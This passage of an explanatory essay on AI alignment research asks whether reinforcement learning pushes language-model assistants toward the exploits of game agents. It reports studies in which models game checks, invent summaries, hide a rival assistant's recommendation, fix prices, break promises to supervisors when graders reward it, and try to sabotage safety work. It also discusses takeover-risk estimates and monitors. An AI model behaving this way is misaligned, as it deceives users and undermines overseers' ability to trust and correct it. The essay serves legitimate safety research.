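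Byrnes then imagines an observer with no social instincts who watches a man called Ahmed stand in a queue. The observer learns that people who queue here get ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. These facts help an observer who already wants ice cream, but they don't make it want to queue, or hesitate to push in if that works better. Understanding what Ahmed wants doesn't change this, because hunters also think about what their prey wants. Byrnes argues that, by default, an agent that learns only from reward treats people as another part of its environment to learn facts about.

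Byrnes illustrates how much pretraining contributes with invented figures for a difficult mathematical proof. A model with random weights might produce a correct proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, RLHF to 1% and RLVR to 30%. On these figures, pretraining multiplies the chance of success by 10⁴⁷ and the later stages multiply it by 300, so pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement, measured in factors of ten. But without the later stages, the model would still fail 999 times in 1,000. An assistant can therefore get nearly all its abilities from human text, even though training on rewards determines which ones people usually see.

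In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022), who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, counted the shift from game agents to language models as good news. He recalled that the way to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) had seemed to be training agents from scratch in many games. Such agents would maximize simple scores, such as survival or winning, and wouldn't know much about human values, so Leike thought that making them safe would have taken a lot of effort.

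A system can know about human values without acting on them, as a con artist does. *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (2023) suggests how this knowledge might still help. It argues that reinforcement learning on a pretrained model builds on concepts the model already has, such as kindness and empathy. Rewarding kind answers can then strengthen an existing concept, whereas an agent trained from scratch starts without any. However, training can also strengthen a related concept, such as pleasing whoever gives the ratings. This seems to have happened to the Llama model that Williams and colleagues trained on users' approval.

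### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Imitation explains an assistant's behavior only if later training preserves what the model imitated. In RLHF, developers usually encourage this with a penalty. Training maximizes

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and r(y) is the reward for an answer y. E[r(y)] is the average reward of the answers that π gives. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the same answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows if the trained model often gives answers that the starting model would rarely give. β (beta) sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

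To find the best possible policy, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such move helps, which means that r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum therefore weights each answer by its starting probability times exp(r/β).

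Suppose an honest answer starts with probability 0.5 and earns a reward of 1, while an exploit starts with probability 0.000001 and earns a reward of 2. The odds of the exploit to the honest answer start at 0.000002 to 1, and training multiplies them by exp((2 − 1)/β).

| β | exp(1/β) | Odds of exploit to honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | about 0.04 to 1 |
| 0.076 | about 500,000 | about 1 to 1 |
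| 0.05 | about 485 million | about 970 to 1 |

Halving the penalty weight β turns a rare exploit into the model's normal answer. With no penalty, the best policy uses the exploit every time, as an agent trained from scratch would if it found it. An assistant falls between a pure imitator and a game agent, and lowering β moves it closer to the game agent.

The formula also has a less obvious consequence. If two answers earn the same reward, their odds stay exactly where the starting model had them. This supports part of Byrnes's argument, which distinguishes kindness that will last from kindness that would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose. The two look the same to a rater, so they earn the same reward. RLHF gets rid of rude and incoherent answers but leaves the ratio between the two kinds of kindness alone. Byrnes thinks this ratio is favorable in current models because, when people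 write kindly, they usually aren't plotting anything. (He expects RLVR to make it worse.)

All this describes the result of perfect training. In practice, a model that produces an exploit once in a million answers may never produce it during training, in which case it can't learn that the exploit earns reward. Clay and colleagues' smaller model failed to learn the film quotation for much the same reason. A low β is therefore less dangerous than it appears in the table, unless the reward leads the model towards the exploit step by step.

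*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty has a more basic problem, which is that it keeps the assistant close to a model of people rather than to people themselves. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has to give some probability to many things people would never do, because it has too little evidence to rule them out. Simple behavior should be especially hard to rule out. Reinforcement learning can then amplify this probability while incurring little penalty.

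Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and favors the simplest. After any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying within a limited divergence from the predictor. The limit depends mainly on the length of the shortest description of the event and the reward. Adding human data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. The predictor is far too demanding to build, so the theorem reveals little about how large the problem is in real models.

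Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, an open language model, played both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher with a reward for how positive the student's replies sounded. With a fixed β, either the teacher learned nothing or the penalty stopped restraining it once it found a high-reward strategy, much as the sharp switch in the table would suggest. They therefore gave the teacher a fixed total budget of divergence for each conversation.

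With a budget of 20 units, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave its empty replies a neutral 0.5 out of 1. Falling silent used much of the budget in the first few turns, but staying silent used almost none. With a budget of 10, the teacher did the same less reliably. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral's teaching above that of the budget-20 version 89% of the time.

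A divergence of 10 allows roughly the behavior that the starting model would show in one of every e¹⁰ (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." The trained model had stayed fairly close to Mixtral but moved much further from human behavior. The experiment was small and its result harmless, and the researchers say today's systems are too weak to show the exact failure they fear. They propose an imitator that asks for help when plausible accounts of human behavior conflict, but they had no practical way to build one.

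### The persona selection model

The formula treats each answer separately, but training a model on one kind of answer can change how it behaves in unrelated conversations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. To predict a story in which David gives his ex-colleague Linda a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job, a model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. Pretraining therefore teaches it to portray a wide range of characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

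Marks and colleagues at Anthropic don't claim the idea as their own. Their version predicts that each training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. They use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts expressing a desire to harm people or take over the world. A person who slips security holes into someone's code is more likely than most to be malicious. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same training no longer has this effect, because writing it is then just following instructions.

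Other results fit the same pattern. A model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. Another model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, it responded in German, although its training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", it continued with making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Its later training probably never rewarded that.

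Researchers have also looked for personas inside models. According to Marks and colleagues, a study of GPT-4o found that the internal feature most strongly controlling emergent misalignment was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Amplifying or suppressing this feature changed how much the model misbehaved. Another team found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how closely it is behaving like an assistant. The axis was already present after pretraining, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

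*Whether, Not Which* (2026) also reports that probes detect emotional content in base models as accurately as in models trained to follow instructions. This suggests that later training rearranges the model's existing representations of emotion instead of creating them. However, representing an emotion in a text is only a small part of having a character, since a novelist can represent a murderer's emotions without being a murderer.

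Later training seems to set the Assistant apart from the other characters a model can play, rather than just select it from among them. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity for the Assistant differs in structure from its activity for other characters. Earlier work found that some trained assistants can recognize their own writing, while base models can't, and the paper attributes this to recognition of the Assistant's style. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) proposes testing the persona model more directly, by seeing how much of an assistant's behavior researchers can understand from questioning its base model.

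### Could the evidence have gone either way?

One reader of *The persona selection model* objected in a forum comment that its supporters could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most insecure code is written by programmers who are careless rather than malicious. If training on it had left models harmless, the reader argued, people would have called that a success for the persona model too.

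A toy calculation supports part of this. Suppose a model starts out 98% confident that the Assistant is a competent helper, who leaves a security hole in 1% of programs. It assigns a 1.9% probability to a careless programmer and 0.1% to a malicious one, each of whom leaves a hole in half of their programs. After many insecure examples, the model practically rules out the competent helper and assigns about 95% to the careless programmer and 5% to the malicious one. Malice has become 50 times more likely than it was at the start, but carelessness is still 19 times as likely as malice.

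One of the authors replied, similarly, that models with emergent misalignment behave maliciously only occasionally, and that the persona model has to explain why they do so more often than before. The author also said the training examples look worse than ordinary carelessness, and estimated that about a sixth of them add, for no apparent reason, a command that gives everyone full access to a file. That would shift the odds further towards malice. The reader still considered many of the examples ordinary bad practice but conceded that the result with bird names is harder to explain away.

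Tice and colleagues, whom Marks and colleagues cite, came close to testing the imitation explanation directly. They added more descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's pretraining text, and the finished assistant behaved worse; adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than Claude's remark about its ancestors, because the researchers changed the text and observed the effect.

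Another commenter thought Marks and colleagues overstate how human assistants are. An assistant can write a whole file of code in one go without getting tired or bored, and it starts its next session with no memory of the work except its notes. The commenter would bet that a language model trained on an alien civilization's text would have more in common with our language models than ours have with us. But an assistant can work in a very unhuman way and still have learned human norms, and the comparison with the boat in CoastRunners depends on those norms.

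### Is there anything behind the persona?

Even if the Assistant is a character, something has to portray it. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what does. At one extreme, the underlying model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. In a course on RLHF, Lambert recounts an exchange in which a forum user asked whether there might be only masks. The writer Gwern replied that masks can't compute, so something beneath them must be doing the acting. Gwern is right, but whatever does the acting needn't have goals, just as a computer running a chess program needn't have a preference about who wins.

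Between these extremes, the model might learn a simple rule for switching between characters. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. If it switched, the assistant as a whole would deceive people even though neither character lies. Similarly, if training rewarded engagement, the model could learn to try different characters until it found one that kept the user talking, and a researcher who studied only the characters would miss either switching rule.

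Game agents show that goal-directed behavior doesn't require a persona. Marks and colleagues point to the programs that learned chess and Go from random weights, which had no characters to draw on. They give two reasons why a chat assistant might still get its goal-directedness from characters. First, post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has. Second, a pretrained model can already portray many people pursuing many goals, so adapting one of these characters is an easier way to earn reward than developing a new kind of agent. Both reasons could weaken if developers do much more reinforcement learning, or train models on tasks unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly.

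An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes for the user. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant a request to calculate a probability with dice, and tails meant a request for a program to poison a city's water supply. When the model continued the message, the coin came up heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model typically split about evenly between the two. So the finished assistant isn't a neutral predictor, even when it writes the user's turn. This could mean that the model itself has preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits affect how it writes other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles which.

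### Goals written in plain language

Another argument for the safety of assistants is based on how people give them goals. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the design of "language agents" avoids the main problems of game agents. Language agents are programs that repeatedly call a language model and store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In one simulated town, an agent named Sam Moore woke up with the goal of running for local office and spent the day asking people for their votes.

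Researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. They could just ask a language agent to stack the bricks, and it would know that flipping one doesn't count. It would also have no reason to drive in circles if told to win a boat race. If two features always occur together in training, such as a line's shape and its color, people can tell a language agent which one matters, and they can also read its plans.

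To illustrate how much this might reduce the risk, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from a 2021 estimate by Carlsmith, which implies a chance of about 10% that AI as capable as people would escape human control with catastrophic results. They multiply four probabilities, including the chance that safe systems are hard to build and the chance that an attempt to seize power would succeed. When they lower some of these for language agents, the result falls to about 0.05%, or to 1.9% with smaller reductions. These figures illustrate the argument but don't test it, because they chose the size of the reductions themselves.

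One of their predictions now has some evidence against it. They expected a language agent that understood what keys were for to collect only as many as it needed, unlike the agent Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests. But the language model in Arghal and colleagues' mazes still picked up useless keys. It was much less persistent than the chest-opening agent, but stating the goal clearly didn't remove every habit it had learned in training.

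The main objection to the argument is that the underlying model might have its own goals. If asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, it could write a plan that secretly served some other purpose. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that the model isn't told that its outputs control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. They add that the model doesn't learn while the agent is running, so it could pursue a long plan only by writing notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

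That answer fits the systems they describe, which wrapped a program around an ordinary chatbot. It is weaker for assistants that developers have trained with RLVR to carry out long tasks using tools, because acting as an agent is then part of what the model has learned. The goal in the prompt also isn't the only one that matters. Training has its own reward, such as passing software tests, and developers can get that reward wrong in the same ways as the boat's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that developers will have an incentive to invest more in reinforcement learning if language agents do worse than reinforcement learning agents at tasks that require practice and experimentation.

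### Human vices

If assistants learn from people, they also learn from people who lie, flatter and seek power. Cicero probably learned its excuses this way. Marks and colleagues accept this and expect dangerous behavior in assistants to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They see this as an advantage because researchers can study many human examples and look for the same traits inside a model. But familiar traits can still do harm in a system running millions of conversations.

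The imitation explanation is also harder to test because models can imitate human vices. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize profit in a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. A profit maximizer would do this, but so would a model imitating a ruthless businessman from a novel. One way to separate the explanations is to look for exploits that make no sense for any human character. Mixtral's silent teacher comes closer to this, since a real teacher would be unlikely to keep responding that way. The boat that kept circling while on fire is a clearer case.

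### How deep do good manners go?

An assistant's good behavior can be stable across ordinary conversations but easy to remove. A few rounds of training on users' approval undid it in Williams and colleagues' Llama model. "The Assistant Axis" also reports that models drift away from the Assistant persona during emotional conversations. An assistant that begins a reply as if agreeing to a harmful request will often continue, because someone who has started to help usually does.

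Training can easily make a model's behavior better or worse. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that heavier reinforcement learning produced worrying signs in Anthropic's earlier models, and that simple additions to training removed some of the worst behavior from newer ones. Leike also notes that it would be fairly easy to make a malicious version of Claude that is just as capable. So imitation seems to give developers a good starting point and a character they can adjust, but training the model on something else can still change that character.

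Doubts about the persona model grow for systems much more capable than any human. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the model is roughly true today. For example, if a robot running Claude is trying to make coffee and a baby is in the way, a friendly persona won't suggest kicking the baby aside, and would reject the plan if it came up. But the essay argues that human text contains no record of how a real superintelligence behaves, let alone a kind one, so a system that becomes superintelligent through reinforcement learning has to extrapolate. Practicing programming and mathematics for reward is also very different from how people grow up and reflect on their values, and the essay concludes that the system wouldn't end up with the values that people would reach.

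One reader of the essay pointed out that people who became far more intelligent would also lack a kind superintelligence to imitate, so the comparison with human growth is less favorable to humans than it looks. Another saw no reason why a model should suddenly start predicting what a superintelligence would do, and thought its existing motives would more likely persist as it became more capable. On that view, the danger is a persona that was never really kind and stops pretending once it has enough power. Rating its answers before then wouldn't reveal this, because it would give the same answers as a kind persona and earn the same reward.

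## Does more reinforcement learning make assistants behave like game agents?

If training on human text keeps assistants mild, training them more heavily on rewards should bring out the exploits that game agents are known for. Two game-playing systems that combined human knowledge with reinforcement learning gave an early indication of this.

### Two mixed systems

Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft better and better tools. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent first learned by imitating people. The internet has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't record which keys the player pressed. So the researchers recorded a small set of games with the key presses, trained a network to infer the player's action from successive frames, and used it to label the online videos. Once the agent had learned to copy the labeled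 actions, they trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks such as getting a diamond.

In Minecraft, if a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, a glitch makes the item appear in the inventory even though the player hasn't crafted it. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it, so the agent learned to collect rewards this way. Because it never had a working crafting table, it couldn't make even a wooden pickaxe.

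A version that had imitated only the first few minutes of people's games didn't fall into this trap. People nearly always make crafting tables and simple tools in those minutes, so the researchers think this version was much more likely to craft properly from the start. An agent that can already craft soon earns more from real tools than from the glitch, so training reinforces making real tools instead. Imitating people protected the agent only when it focused on the skill the agent needed. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of dependence on the starting point "rich-get-richer dynamics".

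In the second system, human knowledge entered through the reward. Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgments of what looks like progress in NetHack to build a reward model, then trained an agent on the reward model's scores. The agent reached the Oracle, a character found somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon, in 40% of attempts. No earlier method had come close to that rate.

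The agent passed the check for reaching the Oracle without leaving the first level. It hunted for a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the agent hallucinate. During a hallucination, every monster on the screen keeps changing appearance at random, and often one eventually looked like the Oracle. If that monster was next to the agent, the check counted it as a success, because it tested only whether the Oracle's symbol was there.

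This flaw was already in the software, but earlier agents hadn't found it. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance led their agent to explore more of the game, including its rarer mechanics. No language model chose the agent's actions, so the case is weak evidence of how an assistant would behave, but it does show that a sensible, human-derived idea of progress can help an agent find an exploit.

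### Gaming rates before and after reinforcement learning

The most direct comparison for language models is *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026). The researchers built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users or developers wouldn't want. In one, the model had to summarize several articles, but one file was empty and the program checking the answers looked only at their format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of the missing article. In another, the model sorted a user's email, which included a colleague's recommendation to switch to a better email assistant. A model might hide that message for innocent reasons, so the researchers also tried a message recommending a new Slack assistant, and counted only how much more often the model hid the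 one about the email assistant.

Every leading model in the study gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

The researchers also compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning. All four gamed more often afterward, by 32% to 170%. The rate rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The training included a lot of mathematics and programming, so the effect seems strongest on tasks like those in training. The smallest increase came from Olmo 3, which had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of two models trained with reinforcement learning before it received any itself.

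Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the "before" models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the models were repeating exploits that had earned reward in training or had learned a general style of reasoning that makes exploits more likely.

Giving a model more time to think had only a small effect. All six models tested this way gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed as much or more when they didn't reason at all, so at least some of this behavior doesn't come from careful scheming. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in four small games with deliberate loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

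Longer tasks leave more room for reward hacking. *SpecBench* gives coding agents tests that cover each feature separately and withholds tests that combine the features. Agents pass nearly all the visible tests, and the benchmark measures the gap between their scores on the two sets. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent asked for a compiler produced 2,900 lines that mostly looked up the answers to the visible tests, which is as blatant as anything in CoastRunners. However, the benchmark counts every extra failure on the hidden tests as reward hacking, and many of them could be ordinary bugs in large programs.

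### Misbehavior that spreads

The boat in CoastRunners learned an exploit that affected only how it played that one game. A language model does many tasks, so an exploit it learns on one could affect its behavior on the others. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in specially written documents or in the prompt, then trained it with reinforcement learning on some of the tasks Anthropic uses to train its real models.

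Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues recount in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) that models trained this way reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, the models also started misbehaving in unrelated ways, including trying to sabotage AI safety work. The persona selection model explains this the same way it explains the effects of training on insecure code: the trained model comes to portray a less trustworthy character.

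A related result supports that explanation. The harm spread less when the researchers used a form of "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training to do the bad thing. Asking for insecure code had a similar effect. The tasks were real, but the researchers planted the knowledge of how to cheat on them, so the experiment shows what can happen once a model learns to hack its rewards, but not how often models would discover the hacks themselves.

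### Measuring reward-seeking

A model that marks every difficult software test to be skipped, only because that worked before, is hacking its reward but isn't reward-seeking, because it isn't acting on a belief about the grader. Researchers saw reward-seeking more directly when they asked a late checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

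Such examples are striking but hard to turn into a measurement, because a model may distrust what it reads in a prompt, or act on a belief without mentioning it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed the beliefs themselves. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain way of writing Python, called list comprehensions, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

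grader gap = rate(grader wants f, developer wants the opposite) − rate(grader wants the opposite, developer wants f).

Here f is the feature, such as list comprehensions, and each rate is how often that copy's answers have the feature rather than its opposite. The gap is 100 − 0 = 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader and −100 for one that always follows the developer. Using two copies controls for the possibility that reading about list comprehensions just makes a model use them more, since both copies would then do so equally and the gap would be zero.

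Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap tended to grow during training, whether the grader was set against users or OpenAI's leadership, but it stayed small when they set two other authorities against each other. Training had made the model more sensitive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

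The same work also tested something more serious than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. The figures come from Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), except for the gap, which is the difference between the two rates.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
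|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The third column shows that when the late checkpoint believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the earlier one had. A safety test that the model recognized as rewarding honesty would therefore have shown an improvement, even though the model had become far more willing to break its promise for a reward.

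The method also gave sensible results where the researchers knew what to expect. They trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each model had its largest gap in favor of the one it was trained to please. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained a model to hack its rewards. That model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less for a second, weaker reward hacker.

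The public never used any of these models. Schoen, a co-author of the study, argued in a forum comment that released Claude models behave better because they have had safety training, and that earlier Claude checkpoints without it would look much like the ones in the study. Schoen may be right, but the o3 result alone can't show how much of the tendency survives safety training. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that was already reasoning at great length about what its environment was "really about" when its alignment training began.

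The rise isn't universal either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo also showed the smallest increase in gaming in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' comparison. Two things could explain both results: Olmo's earlier version may have already copied the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning, or its training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking. A single failed replication can't show which explanation is right, but it does rule out the idea that any amount of RLVR turns a model into a reward-seeker.

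### Why varied training might favor it

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that sometimes occurs, and it strengthens that behavior faster if it earns more than the alternatives. Biologists describe the spread of genes in much the same way. If a behavior makes up a share p of a model's attempts, and A is how much better than average those attempts score, a simple version of the "replicator equation" is

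dp/dt = k × p × A,

where k depends on how fast the model learns. A behavior that scores no better than average (A = 0) doesn't spread, however common it is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested an equation of this kind on a language model's training. Its developers estimated the learning constant from one run and compared predicted with actual gains across 318 runs. How common a behavior was before reinforcement learning helped to predict how common it would be afterwards, but adding its reward advantage made the predictions more accurate.

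We can't tell from the equation which behaviors will have an advantage. One argument is that varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, because every task reinforces them, while a trick that works on one task is reinforced only there. Suppose a model has 1,000 batches of practice, divided equally among its tasks. After n batches on a task, a trick specific to that task earns n/(n + 20) of the maximum reward. Working out what the grader rewards is harder to learn and earns n/(n + 100), but practice on one task may carry over to the others.

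| Number of tasks | Trick for one task | Working out what the grader wants, full carry-over | Working out what the grader wants, no carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

With full carry-over, the general strategy wins once there are more than five tasks, but with no carry-over it never wins. An agent trained on a single game is in the first row, where a general strategy offers little benefit, whereas developers now train assistants on a wide range of tasks.

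*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, develops a fuller model of this kind. It tracks how often an AI reasons about reward on each task, and how well it does with and without such reasoning. Whichever approach the AI uses more gets more practice. In the simulations, reward-seeking can start very rare and still take over if the tasks are varied enough. Each time the starting probability of reward-seeking falls by a given factor, the number of tasks needed for it to take over grows by a roughly constant factor.

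These results depend on two assumptions: that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills do. The essay calls several of its simplifications unrealistic. For instance, getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help the simulated model when it reasons about reward. The essay proposes testing the assumptions on small language models, where researchers could measure the advantage and the carry-over directly.

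Readers raised further doubts. One suggested that motives tied to a particular task might make the best strategies for that task easier to notice and learn. Another pointed out that thinking about the grader takes extra effort, which may not be worthwhile if the model has to do the task well anyway. The same reader observed that arithmetic carries over very well between tasks without being reward-seeking.

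Doing what the user asked, like seeking reward, is a strategy that works nearly everywhere. Reward-seeking does better only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, so developers can reduce its advantage by fixing their graders. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favor and says it's "far from certain" that any of them will arise. Techniques such as inoculation prompting might let a well-meaning model score nearly as well as a reward-seeking one.

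Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to make such arguments more rigorous. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on real language models. Such measurements could help show whether varied training favors reward-seeking, as *Physics of RL* suggests. If it does, developers face an awkward choice, because they also use varied training to make assistants broadly useful.

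### Rewarding good behavior

Good behavior can carry over between tasks too. Jagadeesh and colleagues, at OpenAI, wrote conversations in twelve fields, including law, education and health, that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded the model for showing the traits. They compared it with a model that had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

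The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests in areas such as deception, reward hacking and medical advice, and its average score across all 53 rose by 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a stricter version, the conversations were all about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

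The improvement came from the reward rather than the conversations. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten tests they checked improved significantly. The model whose behavior improved also did better at programming and science questions, so the better behavior did not make it less capable.

The new model was more cautious. It refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the other model, and 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. But when only cases where neither model refused were counted, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

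It is harder to tell whether the model had become better or had learned what graders like, because a reward-seeker would also do well on most of these tests. The researchers tried to address part of this problem by using data from real conversations, which a model is less likely to take for a test. On this data, the new model did better on 14 of 16 tests, but by only 3.6 points on average. Running Højmark and colleagues' experiment on a model trained this way would be more informative, because it would show whether the good behavior disappears when the model believes graders reward something else.

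Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models. They reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker ones on two other models. They suspect their training conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes models less than this implies. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model as it trained on mathematics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Most of the change was in about ten features, and those that grew stronger mainly related to arithmetic symbols, the start of new steps and the markers around formulas.

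The researchers then added the strengthened features to the original model without training it. The share of problems it answered correctly and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, about the same as after reinforcement learning (17.5%). Accuracy changed much less when they ignored the format, so much of the early gain came from presenting answers where the grader could find them. Longer training improved the model's mathematics, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30% to 41%.

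This fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a model already has. But it's weak evidence that heavily trained assistants are safe, because the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and its training offered little opportunity to cheat. Small internal changes can also have large effects on behavior. For example, researchers made GPT-4o misbehave more or less by adjusting a single feature.

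### Where assistants still differ from game agents

On programming tasks with flawed tests, assistants now behave much more like game agents. Reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pass the test instead of doing what the user wants, and the compiler that memorized its answers closely resembles the exploits game agents find. Assistants differ more from game agents on tasks where they have had less training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect gaming to increase more outside programming once developers train models on a wider range of agent tasks.

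Assistants still respond to instructions, whereas the agent that steered the boat in circles in CoastRunners had no way to receive any. When the researchers told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting, every model gamed the setting less often except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely done so to begin with. In a setting where models could meet a sales quota by recording invalid sales, the rate of gaming fell almost to zero. Such instructions worked less well on the programming tasks, and they require someone to know the exploit in advance.

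Giving models an acceptable way to fail also helped sometimes. In the setting with the missing article, telling them to skip any task they couldn't do cut the rate of made-up answers to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still made up an answer 7% of the time. Much of the gaming there seems to have come from models treating an answer as required. Across all three settings with impossible tasks, however, an acceptable way to fail helped the OpenAI and xAI models a lot but barely helped the others.

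Assistants could become harder to correct than game agents in one respect. Moving the targets in CoastRunners would probably have stopped the boat from circling, but a reward-seeking model would look for whatever the new grader rewards, so fixing one flaw would not stop it from seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' pursuit of scores as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to this kind of motive.

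Models sometimes write that they are thinking about the grader, which no Atari agent could do. But Højmark and colleagues warn that what a model writes often doesn't match what it then does. They also note that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. They recommend testing for reward-seeking during training, not only after release, because punishing bad behavior may just teach a model more about what its graders reward.

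## Does evidence from assistants overlook more dangerous designs?

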